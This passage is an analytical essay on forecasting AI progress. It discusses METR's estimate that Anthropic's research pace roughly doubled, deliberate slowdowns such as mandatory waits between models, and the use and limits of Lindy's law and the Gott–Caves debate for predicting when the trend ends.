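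AI may improve faster at research that a computer can check, such as speeding up a program, than at choosing a promising new approach. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that AI will improve rapidly in mathematics and software but slowly elsewhere. The economy as a whole would then change less than the growth in algorithmic efficiency suggests.

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports an economic argument by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that AI growth will slow. They accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress costs more research money than the last. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues against a slowdown by comparing AI research to mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within a few years. This analogy holds only if AI can check its research results about as easily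 as it can check a proof.

### The evidence from Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. This was out of date by November, because METR had found that the pace had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

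If METR is right, Anthropic's algorithms have improved far more than twice as fast as before. In the earlier example, computing contributed 10 of the 17 points gained each year and algorithms contributed 7. If computing still contributed 10, doubling the total to 34 would require 24 points from algorithms, more than three times their earlier contribution.

Infobae cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that the removal makes METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could help others go faster.

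The blogger Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that AI progress has clearly accelerated only if one includes models that Anthropic has not released. He also recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30% in 2026. If most of METR's estimate is right, Greenblatt's forecast was much too low.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI's help doubles the pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a 10 November filing in which the company says it has met this threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), thought it plausible that the company's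 July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

A doubled pace would not show that the growth sustains itself, because Anthropic was also adding staff and computing power. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that progress can be rapid without feedback strong enough to sustain it, and that the feedback can become strong enough before anyone sees an acceleration. The paper also suggests that studying a single company may miss the feedback, because if companies learn from one another's improvements, they can together sustain an acceleration that none could sustain alone.

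### Slowing on purpose

People can also decide to slow AI down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic also waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier for research on later models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

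A rule that made companies wait before using each new model to develop the next could matter a great deal if AI began to speed up its own development sharply. Suppose each model halves the time needed to develop the next, so that successive models take 120, 60, 30 and 15 days. If the halving continued indefinitely, an unlimited number of models would fit into 240 days. With a mandatory 90-day wait before each model could be used this way, the intervals would be 210, 150, 120 and 105 days, and would never fall below 90.

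One company's delay has less effect if its rivals carry on. Google, for example, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Local opposition can also slow the whole industry. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that it led to at least 20 American data centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026. *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi's survey of forecasts that people revised after METR's report, gives the possibility of collective action as one reason why powerful AI might arrive later.

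A curve fitted to past progress contains no information about such decisions. A delay can also mislead forecasters afterwards. If time horizons double every four months, a six-week delay sets progress back by about a third of a doubling, and someone looking only at the results could mistake it for a sign that progress is nearing a technical limit.

### Lindy's law

In May 2026, Scott Alexander proposed on Astral Codex Ten that people who distrust all such models use Lindy's law as a default forecast. Under this rule, something of unknown cause will probably last about as long again as it has already lasted. He imagines walking past a geyser with a sign giving the date of its last eruption. You would be very surprised to see it erupt within the hour if it had last erupted 100,000 years ago, but not if it had erupted ten minutes ago.

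To turn this into a formula, suppose you come across a trend at a random moment in its life. It has lasted T years so far, and the share of its life that has passed is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The trend ends within t more years if that share is already greater than T/(T + t). The chance of this is

1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t).

Alexander dates the current era of AI growth from 2019, so T is 7 years. The chance that the era ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%. The median remaining time is also 7 years, because the formula gives one half when t equals T. The mean is infinite, because a small share of such trends last long enough to raise the average without limit. A tenth last at least another 63 years, and a hundredth at least another 693. Alexander's phrase "on average" is therefore correct only if it refers to the median.

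The result depends heavily on the starting date.

| Start of the trend | Years by May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin | 14 | 12.5% |
| 2017, the transformer | 9 | 18% |
| 2019, Alexander's choice | 7 | 22% |
| September 2024, the first of OpenAI's reasoning models | 1.7 | 54% |

Each date is reasonable for a different trend. AI in general has been improving since 2012, while METR's time horizons began growing faster in about 2024. Alexander himself says that we should count from when the trend last changed shape. For the faster growth, his rule gives about a 54% chance that the trend will change again. That includes the chance that it speeds up, so the chance of a slowdown is lower.

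In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander applied the same rule to inventions. Some sceptics say that human-level AI must be far off because it needs a discovery as important as the transformer. The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives a median wait of nine more years for the next such discovery, and a 25% chance of one within three years, a third of the transformer's age. He thinks it may well come sooner, since there are now far more AI researchers.

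This undercuts the sceptics' certainty, but the 25% depends on which discoveries Alexander chose, in hindsight, to count as comparable. The rule also assumes total ignorance, which no longer holds once he adds what he knows about the number of researchers.

### Gott and Caves

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published the argument in *Nature* in 1993. He had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. If his visit fell at a random point in the wall's life, there was a 50% chance that the wall was between 25% and 75% of the way through that life, and so would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years after his visit. Gott applied the same reasoning to the human species, which he took to be 200,000 years old, and found with 95% confidence that it would last between about 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

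In 2000, the physicist Carlton Caves objected that Gott's rule ignores what people already know. He gathered the ages of 24 dogs and picked the six that were older than ten. By Gott's rule, each had an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet $1,000 on each dog that it would not, and Gott did not accept. A defender can object that the rule assumes a random moment of observation, whereas Caves chose old dogs on purpose. The same objection applies to using the rule on the AI boom, because people who ask whether the boom is about to end have not picked a random moment.

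Caves also pointed out that the formula assumes that, before one learns a trend's age, every tenfold range of durations is equally likely. The trend would be as likely to last between one and ten days as between 1,000 and 10,000 years. Nobody believes this about dogs, because everyone knows roughly how long dogs live. Forecasters know less about AI, but they do know, for example, that investment can't keep growing by 77% a year for another seven years.

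### Does a trend need an explanation?

Some critics go further and say that an unexplained trend is no evidence about the future. A driver who has covered 500 kilometres since filling up should check the fuel gauge before expecting to cover another 500. Share prices that have risen for three years don't reliably rise for three more. On this view, anyone who predicts that AI's growth will continue has to explain what causes it and why those causes will last.

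People who extend trends reply that such explanations often leave out what matters. For example, *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* named processing power as the main driver of AI and argued that Moore's law for transistors was nearly at its end. Even if that was right, the essay overlooked another way to get more computing. Companies bought far more chips, and AI computing grew enormously afterwards. When so much money depends on progress, many people look for a way around each obstacle, and a forecaster can't list in advance everything they will try.

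That reply explains why a trend may outlast a particular obstacle, but it doesn't justify expecting every trend to do so. There is no fair sample for counting how often trends continue, just as there is none for predictions of saturation. Extending a trend also assumes that whatever has driven it so far will keep working.

Alexander demands that people who expect AI to level off either present a model or accept Lindy's law. This is fair, but it applies equally to people who expect AI to speed up. A forecaster can also combine Lindy's law with partial knowledge. Suppose she accepts Alexander's starting date for the present trend but is sure, because of the limit on spending growth, that the trend will end within seven years. Lindy's law alone gives a 50% chance that it ends within seven years and a 22% chance that it ends within two. Dividing 22% by 50% gives her a 44% chance that it ends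 within two years, twice Alexander's figure. She has no reason to make this adjustment if she thinks better algorithms could keep the trend going without such growth in spending.
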